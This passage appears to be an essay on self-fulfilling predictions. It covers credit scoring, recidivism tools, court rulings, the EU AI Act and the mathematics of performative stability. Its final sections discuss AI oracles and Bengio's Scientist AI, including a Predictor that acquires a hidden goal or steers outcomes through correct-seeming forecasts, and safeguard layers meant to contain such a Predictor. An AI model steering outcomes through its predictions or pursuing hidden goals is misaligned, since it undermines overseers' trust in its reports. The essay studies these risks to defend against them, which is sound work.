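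Sometimes the defence is sound. Once a bank run is under way, a depositor who leaves her money in the bank will lose it without saving the bank. If she withdraws it, she contributes only trivially to the failure. She has no control over the outcome and no duty to sacrifice her savings. A government that could have guaranteed the deposits, by contrast, had some control over the outcome.

The hundred lenders who each serve 1% of the market cannot use the same defence. If a lender with 1,000 borrowers switched to the low rate, it would prevent about 400 defaults among them, whatever the other 99 lenders did.

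In harder cases, nobody's contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of a thousand victims, but who together cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. On this view, a newspaper that repeats a baseless forecast of a bank run does wrong even if so many others have printed it that one more makes no difference.

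Responsibility is often easier to assign if we ask what each person should have done. Van Basshuysen discusses a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which seemed to show that countries with public debts above 90% of national income consistently had shrinking economies. Politicians used it to justify spending cuts, and several groups of economists published results that agreed with it. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, and two colleagues found a spreadsheet error and other flaws. Reinhart and Rogoff are responsible for the spreadsheet error. On Van Basshuysen's account, journals, universities, the press and governments would also share responsibility for the paper's influence, because individual scientists often can't control how far their work spreads. But scientists who exaggerate a result to attract attention share responsibility for the attention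 it gets.

Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024), in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, draw a similar distinction within a single system, between the people who model predictions and those who act on them. They argue that a fair prediction model does not by itself make decisions fair. The distinction is useful as long as each side tells the other what it needs to know. Otherwise, the modeller can point to the decision-maker's choice and the decision-maker to the model's accuracy, when neither has found out what would happen at a different interest rate.

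### Scores that may cause reoffending

All three defences come up when courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024) argue in *Making a Murderer* that these estimates may cause some of the crimes they predict. They imagine Tyler, an 18-year-old with no criminal record who is arrested with methamphetamine he meant to sell. A risk tool rates him as likely to reoffend, so the judge rules out probation and sentences him to five years in prison. A cellmate extorts money from him, and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release, he shoots a man dead in a robbery. The prediction has come true, but he would never have met the gang if he had been given probation.

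Scores influence sentences, and prison makes some people more likely to reoffend, for example by cutting them off from their families, making it harder to find work and bringing them into contact with other offenders.

For the first step, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen point to Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. COMPAS, a widely used risk tool, rated him high-risk. The judge cited the assessment in ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision. When Loomis objected, the court answered that it would have imposed the same sentence without considering the score. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that this leaves out whether he would have received the same sentence if the score had been low. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores as one factor among many.

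Surveys suggest that judges use risk scores more often to reduce sentences for low-risk defendants than to increase them for high-risk ones. Judges also frequently depart from the tools' recommendations.

Evidence for the second step is mixed. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite several studies in which imprisoned offenders reoffended more than similar people given other sentences. But Charles Loeffler and Daniel Nagin reviewed natural experiments in *The Impact of Incarceration on Recidivism* (2022) and found that imprisonment had little effect on reoffending in most of them. It was more likely to increase reoffending where prisons put little emphasis on rehabilitation. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen offer only a "proof-of-concept" and don't claim to have found a real case like Tyler's.

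If prison increases reoffending, the usual checks on a tool's accuracy can be badly misleading. In an example from Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, judges happen to have imprisoned defendants with blue hair more often than others. Suppose they have imprisoned 80% of blue-haired defendants and 20% of the rest, and that 50% of people reoffend after prison and 30% after probation, whatever their hair colour.

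| | Reoffend after prison | Reoffend after probation | Reoffend overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue hair | 50% | 30% | 46% |
| Other hair | 50% | 30% | 34% |

A developer who looks only at the last column will find that blue hair predicts crime. If judges then imprison everyone with a predicted risk above 40%, they will imprison all the blue-haired defendants and none of the others. The reoffending rates will move to 50% for blue-haired defendants and 30% for the others, and a retrained tool will predict those same rates. A tool that had started by rating the other defendants as high-risk would have produced the opposite result and been just as accurate. A tool that rated everybody at 30% would also have been just as accurate, but nobody would have gone to prison because of its score, and fewer people would have reoffended.

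The developers of such tools can hardly claim that the problem was unforeseeable. According to Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, the company behind COMPAS wrote that a British reconviction score had strongly influenced its tool. The statisticians who published that score in 1998 warned that it did not account for any effect the sentence itself might have. The company doesn't say in its user guide whether COMPAS accounts for this effect.

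### What developers and users would have to do

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen demand "explainability-in-context". Ordinary explainability covers how a system turns its inputs into a score. They also want people to be able to find out how the score affects the judge's decision and how that decision affects the defendant.

A tool should report at least two predictions for each defendant, one for prison and one for another sentence such as probation. For a blue-haired defendant it would report 50% and 30%, and the judge would see that prison raises the risk. For a member of a violent extremist group who would rejoin it after any sentence, the two predictions might be the same. A 2023 draft of *Making a Murderer* set a weaker requirement, that tools predict only behaviour that does not depend on the prediction. The published version is an improvement, because a judge who saw only the 30% figure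 would not learn how prison was likely to affect the risk.

They then assign duties. Developers should build tools that make these conditional predictions, and should answer for harm that results if they don't. Judges should ask for an audit of a tool's effects before using it and should consider the conditional predictions. Defendants and their lawyers should be able to see the predictions and challenge a sentence that might cause the outcome used to justify it.

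One objection is that the effects can also be good. A low score might keep somebody out of prison and so prevent a later crime. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that their demand is to find out what effects a tool has, and that it leaves open which ones society should welcome. That is reasonable, but it means that people who disagree about outcomes cannot use explainability-in-context to choose between them.

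Critics may also object that nobody will build tools to such a high standard, which would leave defendants dependent on the unaided judgement of judges. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen accept that a judge's hunch can also fulfil itself, and that its effects are even harder to trace. They therefore call for sincere efforts to improve tools that fall short, not for a ban. This leaves their account of liability unclear. If a developer may sell a tool that makes no conditional predictions because nobody yet knows how to make them well, it seems harsh to hold that developer accountable for every harm that follows. It would be fairer to do so only if the developer could have made such predictions at a reasonable cost, or didn't disclose that it couldn't make them.

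A judge who has conditional predictions makes a free and informed choice to imprison a defendant, and the developer can fairly say so. The judge's freedom is a much weaker excuse for the developer if the judge lacks those predictions, for the same reason as in the lending case.

In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) extend the argument from criminal justice to predictive systems in general. They assign responsibilities to developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers, and complain that researchers who study bias and discrimination have paid little attention to predictions that shape outcomes. A system can treat every group alike and still lead all of them to a worse outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* reports that Khosrowi and colleagues also ask where a model that can steer outcomes should steer them. Somebody has to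 answer that question even if the developer aims only at accuracy.

### When a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender refused the loan. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score but received only a general explanation. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on December 7, 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*.

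The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations may make such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent, and generally have to let the person contest them. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions. According to the National Law Review, it attributed any harm to the independent decisions of the companies that used its scores.

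The Court rejected this, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The referring court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's reasoning that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in people's protection. The lender could say it had only followed the score, and the agency could say it had only calculated it.

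This ruling is the clearest legal rejection of the claim that a maker only predicts, but it has limits. Whether the agency has made a decision depends on how the lender uses the score, so the same score could count as a decision at one bank but not at another. According to the law firm Michalsons, the Court also sent the case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether an exemption in German law allowed this kind of scoring.

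The ruling doesn't cover the choice among stable outcomes. A borrower with a score of 0.5 could ask for human review and contest the decision, but a reviewer who checked the score against the repayment records would find it correct. The Court's holding doesn't require the agency to look for a different score that would also be correct.

### When a forecaster owes care to strangers

In 2006 the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave its highest rating, AAA, to a complicated investment that the bank ABN AMRO had designed. Local councils in New South Wales bought it and lost most of what they invested in the financial crisis. They had no contract with Standard & Poor's, which argued that its ratings were only opinions.

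The Federal Court of Australia found against Standard & Poor's in 2012, and an appeal court upheld that finding in *ABN AMRO Bank NV v Bathurst Regional Council* (2014). The AAA rating implied that the agency had reasonable grounds for its opinion and had taken reasonable care in forming it, but neither was true. Among other failings, the agency had accepted ABN AMRO's figure for the volatility of the underlying market without calculating its own. It owed a duty of care to investors who would foreseeably rely on the rating, and its disclaimers did not remove that duty. The trial judge divided liability equally between Standard & Poor's, ABN AMRO and the company that had sold the investment to the councils.

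However, the councils were harmed by a bad forecast, while the lending developer's forecast is correct. It may have reasonable grounds in the ordinary sense, since it rests on years of repayment records. Unlike the councils, the borrowers did not rely on the forecast. To use the Bathurst ruling against the developer, they would have to persuade a court that reasonable care includes checking how a score affects the people it describes, which the Bathurst judges did not have to consider.

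### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU's 2024 AI Act is the only one of these rules that deals directly with predictions that influence their own future data. It applies to high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals, recruitment software and some tools for predicting crime. If such a system continues to learn after its release, the developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will influence its future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

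Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

Two phrases in the article could let the lending developer escape its requirements. A system that "continues to learn" clearly includes one that updates itself after every loan. It is less clear that it includes a fixed model that the developer replaces once a year with a newly trained version, although the resulting loop is the same. The word "biased" is also open to dispute. The records correctly show that half of the borrowers defaulted at the high rate, so the developer could say that there is no bias to remove. A regulator could answer that a score is biased if it depends on which interest rate the lender happened to charge first. Under that reading, the article would cover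 the choice among stable outcomes, but its wording doesn't require that reading. The article also doesn't specify which outcome the developer should aim for once it has dealt with the loop.

### Discrimination by a supplier's software

The American company Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued it, alleging that its AI recommendations discriminated against him and others based on race, age and disability. Employers make the final hiring decisions, so Workday could argue that it only makes recommendations.

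The federal court in Northern California let the case go ahead after finding a plausible claim that Workday's tools take part in hiring decisions, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On May 16, 2025, Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of a group of applicants, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* (2025).

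The applicants are relying on disparate impact, a theory that makes an employment practice unlawful if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. They don't have to show that anybody intended to discriminate, so "foreseen but not intended" is no defence. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using the theory, but the order does not prevent private lawsuits like Mobley's.

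Lin's 2025 ruling also bears on the defence that other people made the decisions. She held that all the applicants could use the same evidence on whether the software had a disparate impact, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the outcome depended on the lender's reliance on the score. Workday may still be able to argue at trial that its recommendations made no difference to some applicants.

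Workday has since tried to narrow the case by arguing that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have held the same, but Lin disagreed, HR Dive reports. On June 22, 2026, she also allowed claims under California law to go ahead in part. *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026) quotes her finding that the applicants had sufficiently alleged that Workday "participated in alleged misconduct" from its California headquarters. On July 6, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

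Disparate impact comes closest to reaching the choice among stable outcomes. Under Title VII, the federal law against racial discrimination in employment, applicants can win even if a practice serves a genuine business need. They have to show that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve the same need with less of a racial disparity. (The federal age law has no equivalent rule.)

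Suppose software predicts how long new employees will stay, and managers give less training to those with low predictions, who then leave sooner. A low prediction and a high one might each come true for Black employees. Those employees could argue that publishing the high prediction is an equally accurate and less discriminatory alternative practice that the employer should have adopted. The Workday rulings so far have not addressed this kind of argument.

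Even if a court accepted the argument, it would help only when the stable outcomes differ between protected groups. If employees of every race received the low prediction and left early at the same rate, there would be no disparity to challenge, and the employer could keep using the prediction.

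## Whether aiming at stability makes a predictor safer

A developer who has to show a court or a regulator that it took precautions might say that it trained its model for stability. For stability to count as a safety property, the developer needs to name the hazard it protects against, state the conditions under which the protection works, and give outsiders a way to check those conditions. A fuse, for example, stops wiring from overheating but does not protect somebody who touches a live wire. It works only if its rating suits the wire, and an electrician can check the rating on the label.

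A developer who says "our model is stable" might mean that steering people would not improve the model's performance, that repeated retraining will converge, or that borrowers will not end up in the worse of two outcomes. Each of these claims rules out a different hazard and needs its own evidence.

### Steering and runaway retraining

Training for stability removes the reward for steering, as long as nobody selects among versions of the model by how well they did after deployment. An auditor can check this by reading the training code and asking how the developer chose the final version. But the condition can fail without anybody at the company intending it. *Joint Scoring Rules* points out that economic competition can select for steering much as training can. If customers buy from whichever forecaster has the best record, they will choose any forecasters whose records are best because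 their forecasts move the market.

Farina and Perdomo give a different reason to want stability: it prevents a runaway feedback loop. A developer whose model fits its own data badly will retrain it, which changes the data and leads to more retraining. A stable model gives the developer no reason to continue. Retraining is sure to settle if the model's influence is weak, or if the developer picks at random among all past versions. But a model that has settled can still have bad effects. In the lending case, a first estimate of 0.35 leads after one round to a high interest rate and many defaults, which then persist.

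Stability is also easy to check, which counts in its favour. An auditor can measure how far a model is from being stable by

$$\text{gap}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)] - \min_{\theta'}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta')]$$

Both terms use only data that the deployed model has produced. If the lending developer publishes 0.48 and half of the borrowers default, the auditor can calculate from the repayment records that the gap is 0.02 squared, or 0.0004. The auditor can't tell from the same records whether the model is optimal.

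### When ruin is easier to predict

A developer could avoid getting stuck at a bad stable outcome by aiming for the lowest performative risk instead. This works in the original lending case because the optimal prediction, 0.1, also leads to fewer defaults. With a small change to the example, the optimal prediction becomes the one that leads to more defaults.

Suppose the high interest rate is harsher, so that 95% of the borrowers default at that rate instead of 50%. At the low rate, 10% still default, and the lender's cut-off is still 0.3.

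| Prediction | Error if borrowers pay the low rate | Error if borrowers pay the high rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.0475 |

Both predictions are stable. The performative risk is 0.09 for a prediction of 0.10 and 0.0475 for a prediction of 0.95, so the optimal predictor publishes 0.95, and 950 out of 1,000 borrowers default instead of 100. The risk is lower at 0.95 because outcomes are easier to predict when nearly everybody defaults: a forecaster who expects a default is nearly always right.

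A developer who minimised performative risk would deliberately switch from 0.1 to 0.95. The switch would raise the error on the existing records from 0.09 to 0.81, so the whole reduction in performative risk comes from steering. A developer who trains for stability and now publishes 0.1 would never make that switch, because they would compare both figures on the same low-rate records. This protects the borrowers even if nobody has considered their welfare.

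The same comparison also works against them. If the first estimate is above 0.3, one round of retraining moves it to 0.95. On the new records, switching to 0.1 would raise the error from 0.0475 to 0.77, so the developer keeps the estimate at 0.95.

Which aim is better for the borrowers depends on how many of them default at the high rate. If between 10% and 90% do, the low-rate outcome has the smaller error, so an optimal predictor leads to it from any starting point. If more than 90% do, an optimal predictor leads to ruin from any starting point, while training for stability avoids ruin only when the developer starts in the right place.

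### When retraining finds the worst model

One might still hope that stability at least secures a low error. Miller and colleagues proved that it need not, even with a well-behaved loss and only one stable model. Their example is abstract, but we can read it as a story about a video platform. Let θ be how heavily the platform promotes some type of video, and let *z* be viewers' appetite for it. The loss is

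$$\ell(z;\theta) = -\beta\theta z + \frac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$$

The first term is what the platform earns by promoting videos that viewers want, with its sign reversed, and the second is the cost of promotion. Promotion also creates appetite, so that *z* = εθ. Substituting this into the loss gives the performative risk:

$$PR(\theta) = \left(\frac{\gamma}{2} - \varepsilon\beta\right)\theta^2$$

Retraining treats the current appetite as fixed. The best level of promotion for an appetite of *z* is β*z*/γ, so each round multiplies θ by εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, this multiplier is below 1 and promotion shrinks towards zero, which is the only stable level. But if ε is greater than γ/(2β), the bracket in the performative risk is negative, so any amount of promotion does better than none. When ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining therefore converges to the model with the highest performative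 risk.

For example, let β and γ both be 1 and ε be 0.75, and let the platform start with θ at 1.

| Round of retraining | Promotion | Profit if appetite stayed the same | Profit after viewers react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.25 (no change yet) | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

In every round, the platform's analysts make a change that would increase profit on the current data, and profit falls. Eventually the platform promotes nothing and earns nothing. Miller and colleagues can make the loss from settling on the stable model as large as they like by allowing a wider range of θ.

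If we instead score the same platform on half the squared difference between promotion and appetite, retraining goes through exactly the same models, but the last one is now the best possible, with zero error. The two losses differ by half the square of *z*. This term depends on viewers' appetite and not directly on the model, so training on fixed data can't take it into account. An auditor who knows only that a model is stable therefore can't tell whether it is the best model or the worst.

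"Worst" here means worst for the platform. If the videos are addictive, viewers may be better off when the platform stops promoting them, just as the borrowers in the 95% example are better off with the less accurate predictor. Miller and colleagues show that stability doesn't guarantee good performance, which matters to the firm and often to its customers, but they don't show that stable models tend to harm people.

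### How far apart stable and optimal models can be

If a predictor has little influence, the choice between the two aims makes little difference. Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model lies close to every optimal one:

$$\|\theta_{PO} - \theta_{PS}\| \le \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

*L<sub>z</sub>* limits how fast the loss changes with the data, and ε and γ are again the strength of the influence and the curvature of the loss. Let *d* be the distance between the two models. On the stable model's own data, the optimal model's loss is higher by at least γ*d*²/2, because the loss curves upwards from its lowest point. Moving to the data that the optimal model produces can lower its loss by at most *L<sub>z</sub>*ε*d*. The optimal model's loss on its own data can't be higher than the stable model's loss on its own data, so γ*d*²/2 is at most *L<sub>z</sub>*ε*d*, and *d* is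 therefore at most 2*L<sub>z</sub>*ε/γ.

In the biased coin example, the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.75 and the optimal model with probability 0.83, a difference of about 0.08. The theorem allows a difference of up to 0.2. If the prediction moved the coin's odds a tenth as much, the theorem would allow up to 0.02, and the actual difference would be about 0.004.

The bound doesn't help with the video platform. Once ε exceeds γ/(2β), the distance it permits is larger than the whole range of promotion levels, from zero to the highest allowed, so it rules nothing out. The bound doesn't apply to the lending case, because the default rate jumps at the cut-off. In the 95% version, the stable prediction of 0.1 is 0.85 away from the optimal one.

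The bound is a safety property with stated conditions, but an outsider can't easily check them. To estimate ε, an auditor has to know how people would respond to models that the developer has not deployed. This takes an experiment or a natural comparison, so it is harder to check that a stable model is close to the optimal one than to check that it is stable.

### Groups that a stable model leaves behind

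A model can have a low average error because some people have left the data. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, give an example with two groups of users. A service has to choose one setting for everybody. Group A wants 1, group B wants 0, and each user's loss is the squared distance between the setting and what they want. Group A starts with 70% of the users. After each round, the share of users in the group with the lower loss grows by a tenth of the difference between the two losses.

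The best single setting for the first population is 0.7. Group A's loss is then 0.09 and group B's is 0.49, so group A grows to 74% of the population. The next setting is 0.74, which raises group B's loss further. Group A's share then rises to 79%, 85%, 91% and 99.8%, and after one more round group B is gone. Meanwhile, the average loss falls from 0.21 to zero. The final model is stable and makes no errors on the people who remain, but the records an auditor would use to check it no longer include the people it failed.

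If group B had started with 70%, group A would have disappeared instead. The service does not inherently favor either group, and whichever is larger at the start stays.

Disparities can also grow when nobody leaves. In another example from Jin and colleagues, a selection system accepts people whose measured score passes a threshold. Everyone's true score is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people with at least 0.5 are qualified. Group A can inflate its scores considerably, and group B hardly at all. The developer keeps raising the threshold to allow for the inflation until it settles at 0.625. The system then classifies everyone in group A correctly but only 88% of group B. All of its mistakes are rejections, which exclude nearly a quarter of group B's qualified members. Group B makes up 30% of the population, and lowering the threshold for everyone would cause more errors in group A than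 it removed in group B.

Standard remedies for this include penalizing differences between groups and giving more weight to the group with the higher loss. Jin and colleagues found that common versions of both can prevent retraining from settling when the population reacts to the model. They designed alternatives that reduce the disparity and still converge, under conditions much like those Perdomo and colleagues assume for ordinary retraining. Fairness and stability are therefore compatible, but a developer who promises only stability has a reason to drop a fairness remedy that disrupts it.

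### Success by the system's own measures

In all of these examples the developer can at least trust its measure of success. *Agentic Digital Twins* (Burr, Enzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the measure itself is unreliable. A digital twin is a computer model of a physical system, such as a factory or a city, that exchanges data with it. Burr and colleagues warn of "performative lock-in", in which a system looks optimal by metrics that it created.

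Burr and colleagues give the example of a city whose digital twin models the risk of flooding but not of dangerous heat. Planners use it to decide where to build and what to protect, and insurers use it to assess property. Over time the city's investments and records come to reflect flood risk, so the original choice of what to model looks correct and is hard to change. Retraining would not help, because a model that predicts floods well has no error to correct. They add in a footnote that if the metrics are sophisticated enough and change with circumstances, lock-in might be a form of optimal steering.

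The argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how often lock-in happens or how hard it is to escape. The city in the example could escape if somebody looked at hospital records during a heatwave. But the example does show that the evidence has to come from outside the system. An auditor who checks for stability uses the developer's own loss and records, so the check can't reveal a harm that neither includes.

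*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* concludes that the right response to performativity is "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking". The two are less opposed than the paper suggests, since a hospital can retrain its model and also keep asking patients and doctors what the model has changed. But staff tend to investigate a model when its predictions start to fail, so a stable model removes one of the usual reasons to ask.

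### Guarantees that hold only at equilibrium

Some accuracy guarantees are available only after retraining has settled. Mahrous and Di Pietro also calculated how a 90% guarantee weakens if the developer's model is still a distance *d* from the stable one. The prediction sets contain the true outcome at equilibrium in at least (90% − *L* × *d*) of cases, where *L* again limits how far the data can shift when the model changes. If *L* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1, the guarantee drops to 85%.

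They use lending to explain what determines *L*. Suppose a bank lends to applicants whose scores pass a threshold, and receiving a loan changes an applicant's chance of repaying by λ. Moving the threshold affects only the applicants whose scores it passes over. *L* is λ*B*, where *B* is the greatest density of scores anywhere on the scale. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, *B* is 1, so a λ of 0.4 makes *L* 0.4 and the guarantee is available. If scores bunch three times as densely around the threshold, *L* can reach 1.2, and no method can provide a useful guarantee in every such case.

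The proof shows why strong influence is so troublesome. For example, an event might always be one percentage point more likely than the published prediction, up to a ceiling of 99%, or always one point less likely, down to a floor of 1%. After a prediction of 50%, the event happens 51% of the time in the first case and 49% in the second, and it takes thousands of records to tell these apart. Yet retraining leads to 99% in the first case and 1% in the second, so a developer with limited data can't know which equilibrium to prepare for.

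This guarantee meets the standard for a safety property better than most. The hazard it covers is a prediction set that misses the truth too often, and its conditions are explicit. But it doesn't protect the borrowers. In the 95% example, a developer could meet a 90% target by predicting "default" for everybody at the high rate, which would be right 95% of the time, or by predicting "repay" for everybody at the low rate, which would be right 90% of the time.

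### Oracles that only answer questions

Researchers who worry about very capable AI have long considered building an oracle, a system that answers questions and does not act. Self-fulfilling predictions complicate this plan because an oracle's answers can still affect the world. Oesterheld and colleagues treat a prediction that matches its own consequences as a standard of honesty, since nobody can rely on an answer that stops being true when people hear it. But they add that such predictions "are not all one might care about", especially with superhuman systems. They think an oracle would ideally not consider how to influence the world. Failing that, it should choose good self-fulfilling predictions over bad ones, or people should consult it only when there is exactly one self-fulfilling prediction and it is desirable.

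*Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, proposes a way to stop an oracle from considering its own influence. The operators sometimes erase the oracle's answer before anyone reads it, and they score the oracle only when they do. The oracle then does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. That question usually has a single answer, so the oracle has no self-fulfilling predictions to choose among and gains nothing by manipulating the reader.

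*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* objects that anyone who reads such an answer is no longer in the situation it describes. The wheat economist in Grunberg and Modigliani's example had this problem, because a price of $13 was correct only while no farmer heard it. The objection shows that the answers may mislead, but not that the oracle would manipulate anyone. A reader can also act on the answer in a way that makes it true. If a lender without a score charges the high rate, the oracle answers 0.95, and a lender who reads this has good reason to keep charging that rate.

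The paper proposes that the oracle should instead report a set of probabilities, chosen by a fixed rule. If a reader believes any part of the set, the resulting probability must also be in the set, and every probability in the set must result from believing some part of it. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets both conditions. In the founder's case, the paper assumes that her startup has a 0.4 probability of success if the oracle declines to answer. The rule then gives every value from 0.1 to about 0.26 and a few scattered values up to 0.4. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although either would be accurate if announced. A more inclusive version of the rule gives the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9.

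The rule takes the choice away from the oracle, but whoever picks the version of the rule still affects the founder. The paper assumes that ambiguity unsettles people and pulls the outcome back towards 40%, so announcing the whole range gives about a 41% chance of success, while announcing 0.9 alone would have given 90%. The paper accepts that choosing between the two versions is a real decision. In the lending case, a set would be useful if it prompted the lender to ask which interest rate goes with which figure, but not if the lender's software needed a single number.

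### What Bengio's Scientist AI claims and concedes

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the first full account of Scientist AI, acknowledged that even a purely predictive AI might in effect be free to choose among several predictions if each would come true once made. It added that some of the dangers of AI agents could then apply to the predictor.

Bengio and colleagues responded in 2026 by dividing the system in two. A Predictor estimates how likely statements are, including statements about what would happen if the system published a particular figure. Ordinary code around it, called the Scaffold, selects what to publish. If several figures would come true once published, the Scaffold selects one using written criteria that people can audit, and these may favor a safer figure. If no figure would come true, it can publish one that comes close.

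Bengio and colleagues therefore don't rely on stability to select a good outcome. In the 95% example, the Scaffold could query the Predictor about both 0.1 and 0.95, find that 0.95 goes with 850 more defaults per thousand borrowers, and publish 0.1. The protection comes from an explicit preference for fewer defaults, which somebody has to write down. The system as a whole then favors some outcomes over others, even though the Predictor does not. Bengio and colleagues accept something close to this when they note that a system built around a Predictor may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't one.

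This would work only if the Scaffold found the figure 0.1, the Predictor correctly predicted what borrowers would do at the low rate, and the designers counted defaults as a harm. Predicting borrowers' behavior at the low rate is difficult if the lender has never offered it. To teach the Predictor about the effects of publishing, Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which predictions influence outcomes and adding the results to its data. They call the choice of which harms to guard against "an important and very difficult normative question" and do not try to answer it.

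Its main theorem is about a different hazard, a Predictor that acquires a hidden goal. Call a Predictor dangerous if publishing its answers, even after a safety filter has checked them, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set limit. The theorem then says that

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that fit the training objective equally well, before training favours any of them. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the most that training can multiply that share. If one in a million is dangerous and training multiplies the share by at most 100, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, and Bengio and colleagues don't estimate either quantity. They argue that the share is tiny because causing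 serious harm would take many coordinated false answers to the safety filter. They also argue that training won't multiply the share much because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for its effects.

This claim is much more precise than "our model is stable" because it specifies a hazard and the assumptions behind it, including that the starting beliefs and the data are neutral. Those assumptions are harder to check than to state. According to the paper itself, the formal version of the requirement that training ignore consequences is difficult to test or certify from a system's behaviour.

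The theorem also doesn't cover the harm in the lending case. It applies to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. In the lending case, one published figure is enough to keep interest rates high, and that figure isn't mistaken. Bengio and colleagues exclude errors caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, and deployments in which several Predictors interact. The last exclusion would matter in a market like the one with a hundred lenders.

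One of the paper's examples shows how a predictor might steer outcomes without breaking the rules. A marker moves one step left or right at a time. If the Predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true probability. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to treat mirror-image outcomes alike if its starting beliefs don't distinguish between them. It therefore can't guide the marker to a point five steps to the right, because it would have to steer equally towards the point five steps to the left. But it could publish 25% whenever the marker is to the right of the centre and 75% whenever it is to the left. Every forecast would be correct, and the marker would keep returning to the centre. Bengio and colleagues concede that their symmetry requirement does not rule this out.

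The requirement would help the borrowers even less. It applies to competing self-fulfilling answers only if the system's starting beliefs make them equally probable, and there is no reason to expect those beliefs to give a 10% default rate and a 95% default rate the same probability.

*AI Safety*, published in September 2026, presents Scientist AI as one part of a system of safeguards that also needs independent verification and operational controls. In its example, an AI agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the consequences, and a separate layer compares them with limits set by people, then allows the installation, asks for human approval or falls back on a safer option. A lender could handle credit scores in the same way, with a limit on how many defaults a published score may cause. The limit would protect the borrowers, but only if the estimates were undistorted,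 and a Predictor that gains nothing from the outcome has less incentive to distort them.
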